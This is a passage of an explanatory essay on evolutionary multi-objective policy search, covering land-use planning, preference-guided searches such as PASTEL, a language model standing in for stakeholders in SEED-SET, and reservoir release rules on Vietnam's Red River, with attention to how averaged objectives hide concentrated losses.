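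The explanation is that the heuristic could change at most 35 per cent of any cell, while the evolved policy had no such limit. Young and colleagues draw the lesson "pick your battles right, and you'll win overall" from the evolved policy, which made a few very large changes in the cells where they helped most and changed less elsewhere.

The count of one means that the evolved policy's advantage over the heuristic exists almost entirely in the average. The evolved policy didn't necessarily do worse in the other 24,203 cases, because neither policy dominates if one changes more of a cell than the other and also takes up more carbon there.

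There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of that advantage. First, the heuristic had to respect a limit per cell and the evolved policy did not, and the group doesn't report a comparison under the same rule. Second, large changes are rare in the historical data, so the predictor has to extrapolate for the changes that produced the advantage. Partly for this reason, the group chose a neural network over a model that had slightly smaller errors on recent global data but gave implausibly low figures for large changes. The network's estimates for complete conversions generally agree with BLUE on whether carbon goes up or down. Young and colleagues don't report running the evolved policy through BLUE itself, which would have been a stronger check.

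The policy recommended almost no change in dry regions such as the Sahara and Central Asia. It recommended more change, mostly from cropland to forest, in the US Midwest, the Pampas, continental Europe, the Gulf of Guinea, and South and Southeast Asia. Many people farm in these places.

### Ten cells with the same average

An invented example shows what an average leaves out. Ten cells of equal size each have 100 households farming equal plots. A hectare of new forest takes up 60 tonnes of carbon in eight of the cells and 100 tonnes in the other two. An even plan turns 20 per cent of every cell into forest. A concentrated plan turns the two high-carbon cells entirely into forest and leaves the other eight unchanged.

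| | Average share changed | Average emissions (tonnes per hectare) | Who loses land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even plan | 20% | −13.6 | 1,000 households lose a fifth each |
| Concentrated plan | 20% | −20 | 200 households lose everything, 800 lose nothing |

Across the ten cells together, the concentrated plan dominates the even plan because it changes the same amount of land and takes up more carbon, but it does not dominate in any single cell. In the two high-carbon cells it changes more land and takes up more carbon, and in the other eight it changes less land and takes up less carbon. The 24,204 test cases follow the same pattern.

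If the loss is spread out, a family that gives up a fifth of its land can choose its worst field and keep farming. Under the concentrated plan, a family loses all its land and has to find other work and perhaps move. If the harm to a family grows faster than the area it loses, the concentrated plan does more harm in total, as well as distributing it less equally.

It could still be the better plan. A government might find it easier to pay 200 households generously than to negotiate with 1,000, and some families might be glad to sell. But that depends on money and consent, and the fitness function includes neither.

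Using the averages also assumes a planner who can trade one cell against another, and nobody has authority over both Iowa and Ghana. Young and colleagues illustrate their public demonstration with a cell in the United Kingdom, where a policy from the middle of the front would change the use of 28.96 per cent of the land to cut emissions by about 26 tonnes per hectare. That policy is on the front because of its worldwide results. As with the Covid-19 dashboard, a British council could adjust the plan by hand but would need a new search to find the best one for its own area. Miikkulainen, Banifatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Decision-Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues*, a report on a workshop in Geneva, note that the tool needs separate training for each country because land use and policies differ so much.

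### Cropland as a third objective

With only two objectives, a policy could remove so much cropland that food ran short. Young and colleagues therefore ran the search again with a third objective, minimizing the change in cropland. This treats the current amount as enough, though they note that a user could set a different level.

The Perfect Heuristic did badly on carbon and on total change when all cropland was off limits, the simplest way to protect crops. Evolution found a range of compromises, and policies that gave up more cropland generally did better on the other two objectives. Some policies still beat the ordinary Perfect Heuristic on all three objectives. The policy that the group examines most closely removes slightly less cropland and more pasture than the heuristic does.

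Cognizant's *Discovering smarter land-use strategies with AI* (2025), a post by the paper's first author, describes the result as a shift away from crops to pasture and "other less essential areas". Herders depend on pasture for their living, though it may be less essential to the food supply. If the two high-carbon cells in the ten-cell example are pasture, 200 herding households lose everything under the concentrated plan, yet the plan scores perfectly on the third objective because no cropland changes.

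The new objective mainly serves consumers of food, and it helps farmers only when what is good for the food supply is also good for them. It is an average, so one district can lose all its crops if others keep theirs. A field of coffee counts the same as a field of wheat because the system pools all crops.

The group's list of further objectives includes food production, water use, nitrate pollution and regional differences in the cost of converting land, all of which would make the system more useful. The list omits the livelihoods of the people on the land, their rights to it and who they are. LUH2 could not supply data on these because it records only what land is used for.

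### How a cap or a group measure would change the fitness

A developer who wanted to protect individual places could do so with little extra code. Let cᵢ be the share of cell i that changes. The present cost objective is the average of the cᵢ. A cap adds the rule that no cᵢ may exceed some limit k, and the search then looks for the best plan within it. In the ten-cell example, with average change held at 20 per cent, the best plans are these:

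| Largest change allowed in any cell | Change in the two high-carbon cells | Change in each of the other eight | Average emissions (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | −20 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | −16 |
| 35% | 35% | 16.25% | −14.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | −13.6 |

A table like this would let an official see how much each degree of protection worsens the carbon result, but someone still has to choose k. If nobody wants to fix k in advance, the largest cᵢ can be a separate objective, which is a form of the rule that favours the worst-off. Both the even and the concentrated plan would then stay on the front. Another option is to average the squares of the cᵢ. The even plan then scores 0.04 and the concentrated plan 0.2, so one total loss counts as five times as bad as five losses of a fifth.

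All three changes protect cells, and a cell of 770 square kilometres can hold thousands of farms. Suppose one landowner holds half of a cell and smallholders farm the rest. A cap of 50 per cent would allow a plan that takes all of the smallholders' land and none of the landowner's.

To prevent that, the fitness would need outcomes by group, such as

loss of group g = land that g loses ÷ land that g uses now

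with a separate objective for each group, or one objective for the group with the largest loss. Meyerson and colleagues recommend breaking down costs and benefits by affected population in their discussion of systems of this kind. They also suggest that a user might fold unfairness into a single cost figure, on the grounds that any departure from ideal fairness is a cost to society. That would be simpler to search on, but it needs a rate of exchange between fairness and money.

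The larger obstacle is data, because a developer would need an agricultural census or a land register for every region, and customary land rights may appear in neither. Someone would also have to decide which groups to distinguish. Tenants and owners are an obvious pair, but a plan that treats them equally could still burden mainly one ethnic group, or women who farm land their husbands own.

### Project Resilience and its four roles

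So far the developers have made nearly all of these choices and supplied the starting ideas. Using RHEA, the framework from the pandemic contest, they added two hand-designed policies to the first generation, one that changes nothing and one that turns as much land as possible into forest. When they left both out, ten runs of the search failed to find the half of the front with small changes, which they consider the most realistic. An official would therefore see modest options only if someone had thought to include the "change nothing" policy at the start.

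Project Resilience is the group's proposal for letting other people in. It is a volunteer project that grew out of the pandemic contest, and ITU, the UN agency that had been a partner in the contest, hosts it. Land use was its first application. Meyerson and colleagues describe four roles and a sequence of steps:

1. The decision-maker defines the problem.
2. Experts build models for it and make them public, while moderators openly supervise what the experts contribute.
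3. The public comments. People can suggest what to do in a particular situation, or how to improve the models, for example by adding information or modifying the objectives.
4. Experts revise their models in response.
5. After "sufficient discussion", the decision-maker looks at the public's suggestions, the models' suggestions and the Pareto front, and decides.
6. The decision-maker explains what was considered and the reasons for the choice.

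The public would also have an app for trying out the models and flagging problems. A farmer in one of the two high-carbon cells could use it to find that the plan takes all her land, and ask for a cap on how much it can take. This would be an improvement, because nobody under the Covid-19 restrictions had a comparable way to seek changes to the objectives.

The decision-maker has the first and final say. The plan doesn't require anyone to adopt the farmer's cap, though an official who ignored it would have to explain the decision publicly. This arrangement is reasonable where voters can remove the official. It offers less to people whose government doesn't answer to them, or who live across a border from the government that decides.

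On standing, the plan also doesn't distinguish a household that would lose its land from a commenter on another continent. On aggregation, it gives no rule for combining conflicting comments. Without one, those who write most may have the most influence, as in Baum's example of the Microsoft chatbot. The plan also doesn't specify who appoints the moderators or who decides when there has been enough discussion. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that imbalances of power and information are fundamental to the problem, and hope that separating the steps will make it easier to see which ones need changing.

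The order of the steps also matters, because the public joins after the decision-maker has defined the problem. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, which more than 30 organisations signed in July 2026, objects to a similar order in international AI policy, where bodies often invite civil society "to comment after priorities have already been established". The letter concerns the AI for Good Global Commission, a different ITU body, and doesn't discuss Project Resilience. Project Resilience does at least allow comments on the objectives, but adding tenants' losses would be easier before experts had spent months building models.

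The roles look somewhat different in *Project Resilience*, Cognizant's page about the platform. "Experts" have become "technical builders", who gather data, train models and build apps. That description fits a programmer better than a specialist in land tenure. Moderators review and approve proposals and projects, so they can keep an idea off the platform. Members of the public explore projects, suggest policies and share feedback, but the page doesn't mention them changing an objective.

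### How much of it operates in 2026

Volunteers began building the platform in spring 2022. At the Geneva workshop in July 2023, the organisers spoke of launching it in 2023 or 2024, and participants named funding, mandates and trust among the obstacles. The workshop report lists 37 attendees from UN agencies, consultancies, technology companies, universities and a few public authorities, including Brazil's telecommunications regulator. It lists none from an agriculture ministry or farmers' organisation. ITU describes three working groups, on software, data and "product experience". The product experience group, whose leader was still "TBD", was to identify the platform's users and make sure they could give feedback.

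Parts of the platform do exist. Hodjat (2025), in *Introducing the Project Resilience Walkthrough*, invited researchers, policymakers and anyone else interested to follow a tutorial and submit proposals. To submit one on the Project Resilience website, a person creates a file in the right directory, follows a template and links the proposal to one of the UN's development goals. This process is routine for software developers but unlikely to draw proposals from people such as herders in the Pampas.

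In early 2026 Cognizant's page listed three projects, on climate policy, Covid-19 and land use. The land-use demonstration had won an award for the best pathway to impact at a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, according to a web page by Young (2025). But in an August 2025 post, the company still called the system a proof of concept and described partnering with stakeholders as the next step. Neither Cognizant's page nor the platform's own page names an official who has brought a land-use decision to the platform, or describes a case that has gone through all six steps.

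ITU's current role in Project Resilience is unclear. The project began under ITU's *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*. In October 2026, ITU wrote on the programme's page that it "provided" a platform for AI developers and people with problems to solve. The latest event listed there took place in July 2020. The past tense may mean that the programme has ended, but the page still directs readers to Project Resilience and doesn't mention the project closing.

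## Asking one person for comparisons while the search runs

In the pandemic and land-use systems, developers fixed the objectives before the search began, and officials chose from the results after it ended. A program can instead ask a person for judgements while the search runs. It shows the person a few candidates, uses the answers to choose which to breed from, and then asks about the new ones. The person only has to pick the better of two plans, without assigning a numerical value to a week of school closure.

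The idea is much older than its use on policies. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes interactive evolution as a process in which a human replaces the fitness function and selects the candidates for the next generation. Most such systems follow the Blind Watchmaker, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins in which a user repeatedly chooses from a set of designs. Takagi's survey of the field, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2002), defines it by its reliance on subjective human evaluation. Art and music were natural uses because nobody can write a formula for beauty.

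Goals other than beauty can be just as hard to write down. The textbook chapter *Interactive Neuroevolution* gives the example of NERO, a game in which the player trains simulated battle robots by moving sliders. Each slider sets the reward for one behavior, such as approaching the enemy or staying with teammates. If the player reverses the "approach" slider, the few robots that had been standing still or running away become the most successful parents, and their offspring soon take over. The player can easily change goals as long as the population still contains some robots that suit the new one.

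### Tired and inconsistent judges

A computer can easily score 100 candidates in each of 50 generations, but a person would have to give 5,000 ratings. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) calls user fatigue the biggest drawback of the method, and people tend to tire after relatively few generations. Developers have tried using five rating levels instead of 100, letting users continue from designs that other people had already improved, and training models on a user's earlier ratings to rate the remaining candidates. Such a model predicts opinions as ESP's predictor predicts infections, and it can be wrong in the same way.

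People also change their answers. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, had users rate only representative candidates and estimated the ratings of the rest. Their experiments showed that preferences easily change during the interaction. We can't tell from the answers alone whether users were getting tired or careless, in which case the early answers are better, or learning what was possible, in which case the program should trust the later ones.

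### Forty questions about robots and power grids

Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to earn a reward. They argue that a decision-maker usually adopts only one or a few policies, so having to consider a large set of trade-offs adds work and distracts them. Asking for exact weights at the start is no better, because people rarely know them.

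Their program begins by training a spread of policies without asking anyone. Each policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weights differ from policy to policy. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It shows the decision-maker two policies and records which one they prefer.
2. It fits a model of the decision-maker's preferences, which gives each policy an estimated value μ and an uncertainty σ.
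3. It scores each policy as μ + βσ, so that a policy gets some credit for being hard to judge.
4. It shifts other sets of weights part of the way towards those of the best-scoring policies. If a policy puts 0.5 on speed and the nearest favourite puts 0.9, a half-way shift gives 0.7.
5. It trains policies with the new weights.

High scorers make up 80 per cent of each new batch, and the other 20 per cent have the shifted weights. Li and Guo added the second group because the search tended to get stuck on locally good policies when it used only high scorers.

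The researchers tested the method with 40 questions per run on simulated robots and an electricity system. The decision-maker, also simulated, always preferred one objective, such as forward speed, over the others. For a humanoid robot and a preference for speed, the method's best policy was 2.36 units from the decision-maker's ideal, compared with 3.80 and 4.72 for two methods that ignored preferences. For a walking robot and a preference for saving energy, the best policies from all three methods were about 7.50 units from the ideal. The method's average policy was closer to the ideal in every test, so its most dependable benefit was to give the decision-maker fewer irrelevant options.

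Li and Guo also found that weights set in advance always fell outside the region that the comparisons led to, which supports asking during the search. But a decision-maker with a single priority is a fairly easy case. Officials mostly want some balance between goals, and these comparisons don't show how well forty answers would identify the balance they want.

The electricity test comes closest to public policy. Its three objectives were the benefit to the main grid, the benefit to three small local grids, and the amount of stored energy. The guided policies dominated every policy from an evolutionary method built for this problem. But the main grid and the local grids could have different owners and customers, and whoever answers the forty questions decides how to divide the benefits between them.

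A later version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, adds a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run like a dog. Running like a dog is a goal that people recognise easily but would struggle to define.

### How PASTEL learns a preference

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined pairwise questions with evolution. The policies in their program, PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning), are decision trees, each a series of tests that ends in an action. A tree for schools might test whether infections are rising, then whether hospitals are nearly full, and close the schools only if both are true.

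An official can read such a tree from top to bottom. Some of its qualities belong to the tree as a whole, such as being short enough to audit or being fair on average, and nobody can judge these one branch at a time. PASTEL therefore describes each tree by a list of features, f, and assumes that the user's liking for it is a weighted sum:

v = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ_d f_d

The program tries to learn the weights θ. Milani and colleagues give the example of a policy for approving loans, with a learned weight of 0.3 on the approval rate and 0.8 on fairness. They interpret these weights as meaning that the company puts fairness ahead of approvals, and the loan applicants have no role in the example.

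The program allows for inconsistent answers. It assumes that the user prefers tree i to tree j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(vⱼ − vᵢ)))

where a larger β means more consistent answers. Suppose loan policy A scores 0.7 on approvals and 0.5 on fairness, and policy B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With the weights above, A is worth 0.61 and B is worth 0.71. If β is 10, the company picks B about 73 per cent of the time.

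Each answer moves the estimated weights a little. If the program starts with equal weights of 0.5, it predicts that the user is equally likely to pick A or B. When the user picks B, the program shifts weight towards fairness, because B is better on that feature. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.4 for approvals and 0.6 for fairness. The weights would have moved less if the program had already predicted that the user would probably pick B.

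PASTEL keeps several such estimates at once, three in the experiments, and each round goes as follows.

1. The program sets aside any tree that another tree dominates on the features. Users would nearly always reject it, and this would reveal little about how they trade one feature against another.
2. From the remaining trees it picks the pair for which the two possible answers would push the estimates in the most different directions.
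3. The user chooses one of the pair, and the program updates all the estimates.
4. For each estimate the program runs a separate evolutionary search, with the estimated liking v as fitness. It picks parents by tournament and makes children by swapping branches between two trees. Mutation can change a test or an action, rebuild a branch from recorded examples, or replace a branch with a single action.
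5. New trees that no other tree dominates join the pool for the next question.

After the last question, a vote among the estimates decides which tree to recommend. Every search starts again from the original collection of trees. This gives some protection against a mistaken early answer, because the branches it counted against are still available for breeding.

### Thirty-five simulated users

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two small problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and choosing lanes on a road with potholes. They described each tree by four features. Three were how well it performed, its depth, and its number of end points. The fourth was whether it used a particular measurement (for the pole) or took a particular action (for the road).

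The study used 35 simulated users for each problem, one for every way of dividing the total weight into quarters among the four features. One user might put half the weight on performance and a quarter each on depth and the number of end points. The group ran each user three times, with 20 questions for the pole and 40 for the road. They scored the recommended tree from 0 to 1, where 1 means it matched the best tree that evolution found when given the user's true weights.

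PASTEL did better than a standard method that picks trees on performance alone, and better than one that keeps a current favourite and tests it against random challengers. The group also removed parts of PASTEL one at a time:

| Version | Road with potholes | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No breeding of new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then breeding | 0.716 | 0.986 |
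| Dominated trees left in the questions | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Questions chosen at random | 0.971 | 0.988 |

In the version that produced the 0.716 result, users answered as many questions as before, but all of them were about the original trees. On the road problem those trees were mostly poor, so users compared options they would never have wanted, and the program learned the wrong things from their answers. On the pole problem the original trees were good enough that asking first did no harm. A survey on hypothetical policies could have the same weakness if it goes out before anyone has designed good ones.

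Choosing the questions cleverly made almost no difference. A simpler system may therefore work about as well, though perhaps not with more features or fewer questions.

Milani and colleagues report that PASTEL also beat its rivals at three levels of noise in the answers, with β set to 10, 30 and 50. They label 10 the easy setting and 50 the hard one. But in their formula, a larger β makes answers more consistent, so the "hard" setting should have been the least noisy. Unless their code defines β differently, the test provides little evidence of how PASTEL performs with users who often contradict themselves.

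The group acknowledges that it assumed preferences are fixed and linear, and Suga and colleagues' results cast doubt on the assumption that they are fixed. PASTEL also needs a complete list of the features that matter to the user. Suppose an official prefers a plan because it spares one struggling town, and the town isn't among the features. The program will give weight to whatever else distinguishes the two plans, such as a shorter tree, and breed more short trees. The group's remedy is to show users the learned weights so they can check them. An official who saw a heavy weight on tree length would probably notice that something was wrong.

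No real person has yet used the system in a published test. The group chose simulated users partly because they didn't want to burden people for the sake of a study. That is reasonable for a first version, but it leaves out fatigue, misunderstanding and learning on the job, which have troubled interactive evolution from the beginning. A run with 20 questions takes about five minutes of computing on the pole problem, so a trial with people would be practical.

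### Options that a guided search doesn't generate

Preferences change the list of options when they steer the search, but not when they affect only the final pick. In an invented example, three pandemic plans each have a score for health and a score for keeping society open. A minister weights the scores 0.3 and 0.7, while a transplant patient, for whom infection is dangerous, weights them 0.8 and 0.2.

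| Plan | Health | Openness | Value to the minister | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lax | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

No plan dominates another, so a search without preferences would keep all three on the Pareto front. If the minister answers the questions during the search, the strict plan has the lowest fitness and leaves few descendants. The program then mostly generates variations of the lax plan, and some of them will probably suit the minister better than any plan in the table.

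The minister would have chosen the lax plan either way, but the type of search affects what everyone else can see. With a full front, a patients' group could point to the strict plan and ask why the government rejected it. After a guided search, there may be no strict plan to point to, or only a crude early version. PASTEL would keep such a version in its pool if nothing dominated it, but the breeding would do nothing to improve it. The minister could then truthfully say that the computer had found no good strict plan.

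Unguided searches can miss solutions too. On three of Li and Guo's robot tasks, neither of the methods that ignored preferences found the complete front, and the land-use search also missed part of the front without its hand-designed starting policies. When computing is limited, a search that tries to serve everyone may not serve anyone very well. This is the best argument for guiding a search by preferences, and it is strong where one person bears the consequences, as a robot's owner does.

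For a public policy, an agency could run a separate guided search for each of several people and publish all the results together. The patient's search would then produce well-developed strict plans, and the minister would have to explain the choice between these and the lax ones. The agency could also publish the learned weights, though some ministers would not agree to this. A minister can pick a plan from a front and stay vague about the reasons, but a published weight of 0.3 for health would give voters something specific to dispute.

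### A language model in four roles

Repeatedly questioning several groups takes a lot of their time, and some researchers have asked a language model to answer for them. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the company Saab, presents a method for finding situations that test the ethics of autonomous systems such as rescue drones. The method searches over situations while keeping the system's own policy fixed. It uses Bayesian experimental design, a statistical way of choosing the most informative next trial, rather than evolution. It learns from pairwise comparisons, much as PASTEL does, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, makes the comparisons.

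In one case study, each candidate is a plan for placing small power sources on a standard test model of an electricity network. Four measures describe the result: how evenly voltage is spread (fairness), cost, service to rural and neglected areas (priority), and resilience. In the simpler experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4o a rule to follow. One rule was to prefer the plan with the higher priority score, or the cheaper plan if the two priority scores were within 0.5 of each other. A few lines of code could apply that rule, and when GPT-4o follows it, its answers add no information about anyone's values beyond what the researchers had already written down.

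In a more ambitious experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o to find a fair compromise among four roles. They listed what each role cares about, then removed one item and ran the search again.

| Role | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | fairness, priority | fairness, priority |
| Utility operator | resilience, cost | resilience |
| Community advocate | fairness, priority | fairness, priority |
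| Market operator | cost | cost |

With the first list, the search converged on cheap plans that did little for neglected areas, while the second list led to more expensive plans that served those areas better. Parashar and colleagues explain that cost had more influence when two roles asked for it.

So one word in the utility operator's entry determined how much the plans did for rural customers, and no utility operator had been consulted. The number of roles probably matters as well. The policymaker and the community advocate have identical lists. If the researchers had merged them into one role, cost would have had two supporters in the first list and priority only one. They don't report trying this. They also left GPT-4o to interpret "fair", so it supplied an aggregation rule that nobody had written or approved.

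### How well the stand-in matches people

To check whether GPT-4o's answers were stable, Parashar and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the answers and the choice of language model in a case study with a firefighting drone. The average score of the resulting situations stayed between 5.23 and 5.40, which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on a single prompt. But all the prompts described much the same criterion, and a model can consistently apply a criterion that firefighters or residents don't hold.

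The researchers' only comparison with real people used an older dataset on travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The model saw the details of 12 travellers and then judged which of two invented profiles was more likely to prefer flying. They compared the profiles it picked with the people who had flown. The figures below are in the dataset's units.

| | Average, real air travellers | Average, model's picks | Spread (standard deviation), real | Spread, model's picks |
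|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 125 | 115 | 50 | 20 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 | 24 | 13 |
| Overall cost | 114 | 153 | 33 | 58 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 | 19 | 24 |
| Size of party | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Travel time and party size match fairly well on average, but waiting time and income don't. Parashar and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the program that generated the profiles, which produced long waits and high incomes too often. If they are right, the comparison is a weak test of the language model, because some of the matches could also come from that program. The model's picks also varied much less in travel time than the real travellers did. For a policy, this would be a serious fault, because the people a policy harms are often those with unusual circumstances.

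Even a perfect match of averages wouldn't show that the model can predict what a particular person would choose. A better test would be to hide some real travellers' choices and have the model predict each one. For the power network, researchers could show the same pairs of plans to real utility operators and community advocates, and count how often GPT-4o chose the same plan as they did.

Until someone does this, a language model is most useful for rehearsal. It can show whether a search responds when the criteria change, which measures conflict, and which questions are too confusing to put to a busy person. Parashar and colleagues warn that such stand-ins are sensitive to prompts and need regular checks against human values. They add that testing can be inaccurate if the list of objectives is incomplete, and a stand-in is little help in finding what is missing. GPT-4o was instructed that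 community advocates care about fairness and priority, but a real advocate might also disagree with the advocate from the next district or ask who will own the new equipment.

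## River reservoirs: objectives drawn from competing water users

The operator of a large dam decides every day how much water to release, and the people who depend on the river want different amounts at different times. A power company wants a full reservoir, because water that falls further generates more electricity. A city downstream wants the reservoir partly empty before the rainy season so it can hold back a flood. Farmers want a large release when they plant. A ministry or utility is often responsible for each use, so researchers can ask it what it wants and don't need a language model to guess.

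Water engineers have planned for several objectives at once since the Harvard Water Program of the 1960s. Evolutionary search lets them keep the objectives separate until someone chooses a policy, as in the Covid-19 and land-use systems.

### How the search finds a release rule

Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues (2016), in *Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management*, developed evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS). The older standard method, stochastic dynamic programming, calculates the value of every possible state of the reservoirs. The number of states multiplies with each extra reservoir, and the method can't handle average hydropower and the worst flood in a century in the same problem. EMODPS evolves the rule for releasing water and scores it in a simulation, so an objective can be anything the simulation can calculate. In a test on Hoa Binh, a single Vietnamese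 reservoir simple enough for the older method, the evolved policies dominated that method's solutions.

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, applied EMODPS to the Red River, which rises in southern China and reaches the sea in northern Vietnam. Their rule controls the basin's four largest reservoirs, Hoa Binh among them. It takes in six numbers each day: the water stored in each reservoir, the total inflow and the day of the year. For each dam it returns a release between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum:

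release = Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − cⱼᵢ)² / bⱼᵢ²)

Here the x's are the six inputs, also rescaled. Each term in the outer sum is a bump centred on one situation, such as full reservoirs in August. The c's set the bump's centre, the b's set its width, and w sets how much the dam releases when the inputs match that situation exactly.

Suppose a rule has one input, storage, and two bumps centred at storage levels of 0.2 and 0.8. Both bumps have a width of 0.3, and their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The dam then releases about 12 per cent of the maximum when storage is at 0.2, 37 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.8. The Red River rule has 11 bumps, each with six centres, six widths and four weights (one per dam), which makes 176 numbers for evolution to adjust.

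Unlike the predictor in the Covid-19 system, the simulation doesn't have to learn from past decisions. It calculates the water stored each day by taking the previous day's storage, adding inflow, and subtracting releases and evaporation. A neural network replaces a detailed hydraulic model of the delta, cutting the time to simulate 20 years from days to seconds. Quinn and colleagues had only 51 years of river records, so they generated thousands of artificial years with similar statistics. Any claim about rare floods depends on their assumption that the climate doesn't change.

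Even so, three of the four versions of the search that the group compared took 1.7 million processor-hours on a supercomputer, so a ministry that wanted a different objective could not quickly run the search again.

### Who asked for what on the Red River

At the time of the study, hydropower made up 46 per cent of Vietnam's generating capacity, and 70 per cent of the population worked in agriculture. Floods in the delta, where Hanoi lies, cost an estimated $130 million a year on average. Quinn and colleagues explain where the first set of objectives came from.

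| Concern | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | average daily production at the four dams | the Ministry of Industry and Trade wanted as much as possible, to save on thermal power and imports |
| Water supply | average of the squared daily shortage | the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Development accepted this measure in 2013 |
| Flooding | a penalty that rises with the water level at Hanoi | the Central Committee for Flood and Storm Control suggested it, and stakeholders supplied the alarm levels |

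The agriculture ministry also wanted cautious policies, especially on floods. It took part through a research project on managing the Red and Thai Binh rivers. The project also collected the data for the model.

Squaring the shortage is a value judgement about drought. Five days with a shortage of 2 each score 20 in total, while a single day with a shortage of 10 scores 100, so the search selects policies that spread a shortage over time. But the score uses one figure for the whole delta, so a shortage of 10 counts the same whether every irrigation district goes a little short or one district gets nothing.

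This is a better basis for a fitness function than developers' guesses. The bodies had legal responsibilities, wanted different things, and could object to a measure before the search began. But they were all national. Quinn and colleagues don't identify the stakeholders who supplied the alarm levels, or describe a workshop with farmers, fishers or residents. Fisheries account for 29 per cent of the delta's water demand but have no objective of their own. The flood measure uses only the river's level at Hanoi, so flooding in a village elsewhere counts only if it coincides with high water at Hanoi. People who live around the reservoirs have no objective, and Quinn and colleagues leave ecological effects to future work.

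Other models do include ecology. *Disaggregating for justice in a multi-purpose reservoir system*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, starts from an EMODPS model of the Zambezi in southern Africa. The model's three objectives are hydropower from five reservoirs, water for eight irrigation districts, and flow to the river's delta, a proxy for the health of the delta's ecosystem. A flow target is easy to simulate, but it ignores other damage from dams, such as blocking fish from swimming upstream.

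The thesis separates the merged hydropower and irrigation objectives because the original model did not include how benefits were distributed. Like the land-use averages, a merged objective can hide one district's total loss. Separate objectives would reveal it, but they make the search harder. Giuliani and Castelletti's *Diagnostic Assessment of the Difficulty using Direct Policy Search* reports that a task with just six objectives, on the Susquehanna River in the United States, was very challenging for modern evolutionary programs, partly because few candidates dominate any others.

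### Four versions of the same concerns

Even after people agree on a list of concerns, someone must decide how to turn thousands of simulated days into one score. Quinn and colleagues do this in two steps. The program first combines the days within each simulated run, for example by taking their average or maximum, and then combines the runs, for example by taking their average or the worst one. They evolved policies for four versions of the problem, which they call rival framings.

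| Version | Simulated runs | How runs become a score | Flood objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | the worst run | average daily penalty |
| Worst 1 per cent | 1,000 runs of one year | the result that only 1 per cent of years are worse than | the year's highest level at Hanoi |
| Average | 1,000 runs of one year | the average year, except for the highest flood level | same as worst 1 per cent |
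| Average and steady power | 1,000 runs of one year | as above, plus the year-to-year variation in hydropower | same as worst 1 per cent |

The last three versions also have an objective for how long the river stays above 6 metres, the first alarm level. In addition, they require policies to keep the once-in-a-hundred-years flood no higher than 13.4 metres, the level at which Hanoi's dikes overflow. That is 2.15 metres above the second alarm level of 11.25 metres. Quinn and colleagues set this limit themselves, assuming that stakeholders would want at least that much protection.

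Several policies from the worst-case version, which should have been the most cautious, would let the hundred-year flood overflow the dikes. The group designed this version around the agriculture ministry's wish for conservative policies, and above 11.25 metres its penalty rises with the fourth power of the water level. Those policies did well on hydropower by every version's measure, a result closer to what the other ministry had asked for.

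Much of this is explained by the order of the two steps. The worst-case version averaged damage over each 20-year run and then took the worst of the fifty averages, so one terrible year could be offset by nineteen without floods. Suppose policy A causes 5 units of flood damage every year, while policy B causes none for 19 years and then 80 in one year. B's average is 4, so B would score better under the worst-case version if all the runs looked like this. Under the worst-1-per-cent version, damage would be 80 for B and 5 for A, so A would score better.

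The steep penalty made things worse because a few extreme days could dominate the flood score, which therefore depended heavily on which artificial floods were in the 50 runs. When the group retested every policy on a hundred times as many runs, all the flood scores from the worst-case measure deteriorated, and some policies that had ranked poorly now ranked fairly well. An unreliable flood score gives evolution little basis for selecting policies, which probably left the hydropower objective with more influence over which ones survived.

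The worst-case version also had no limit on flooding, but that may not fully explain the difference. The group compared the best flood policy from each of the two cautious versions, where the limit should matter least. The dikes still overflowed more often under the worst-case policy, though overflows were rare under both.

A compromise policy from the worst-case version keeps the water level in Hoa Binh high for power and relies on Thac Ba, which has 12 per cent of the four reservoirs' storage, to absorb floods. In a wet year the large reservoirs fill and have to spill while Thac Ba still has room. A compromise policy from the worst-1-per-cent version releases water steadily as the reservoirs fill, and the dikes overflow only when all the storage is full. Every option on the worst-case front favours electricity, so an official who picked a middle one would wrongly think she had balanced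 electricity against floods.

None of the versions was best at everything. The worst-1-per-cent policies protected Hanoi in the new tests too, but gave up a good deal of hydropower in an average year. The average-based policies produced more power, but their flood protection got worse in the new tests. Asking for steady power reduced output so much that the steadiest policies generated about as much in an average year as the worst-1-per-cent policies did in a once-in-a-century bad year.

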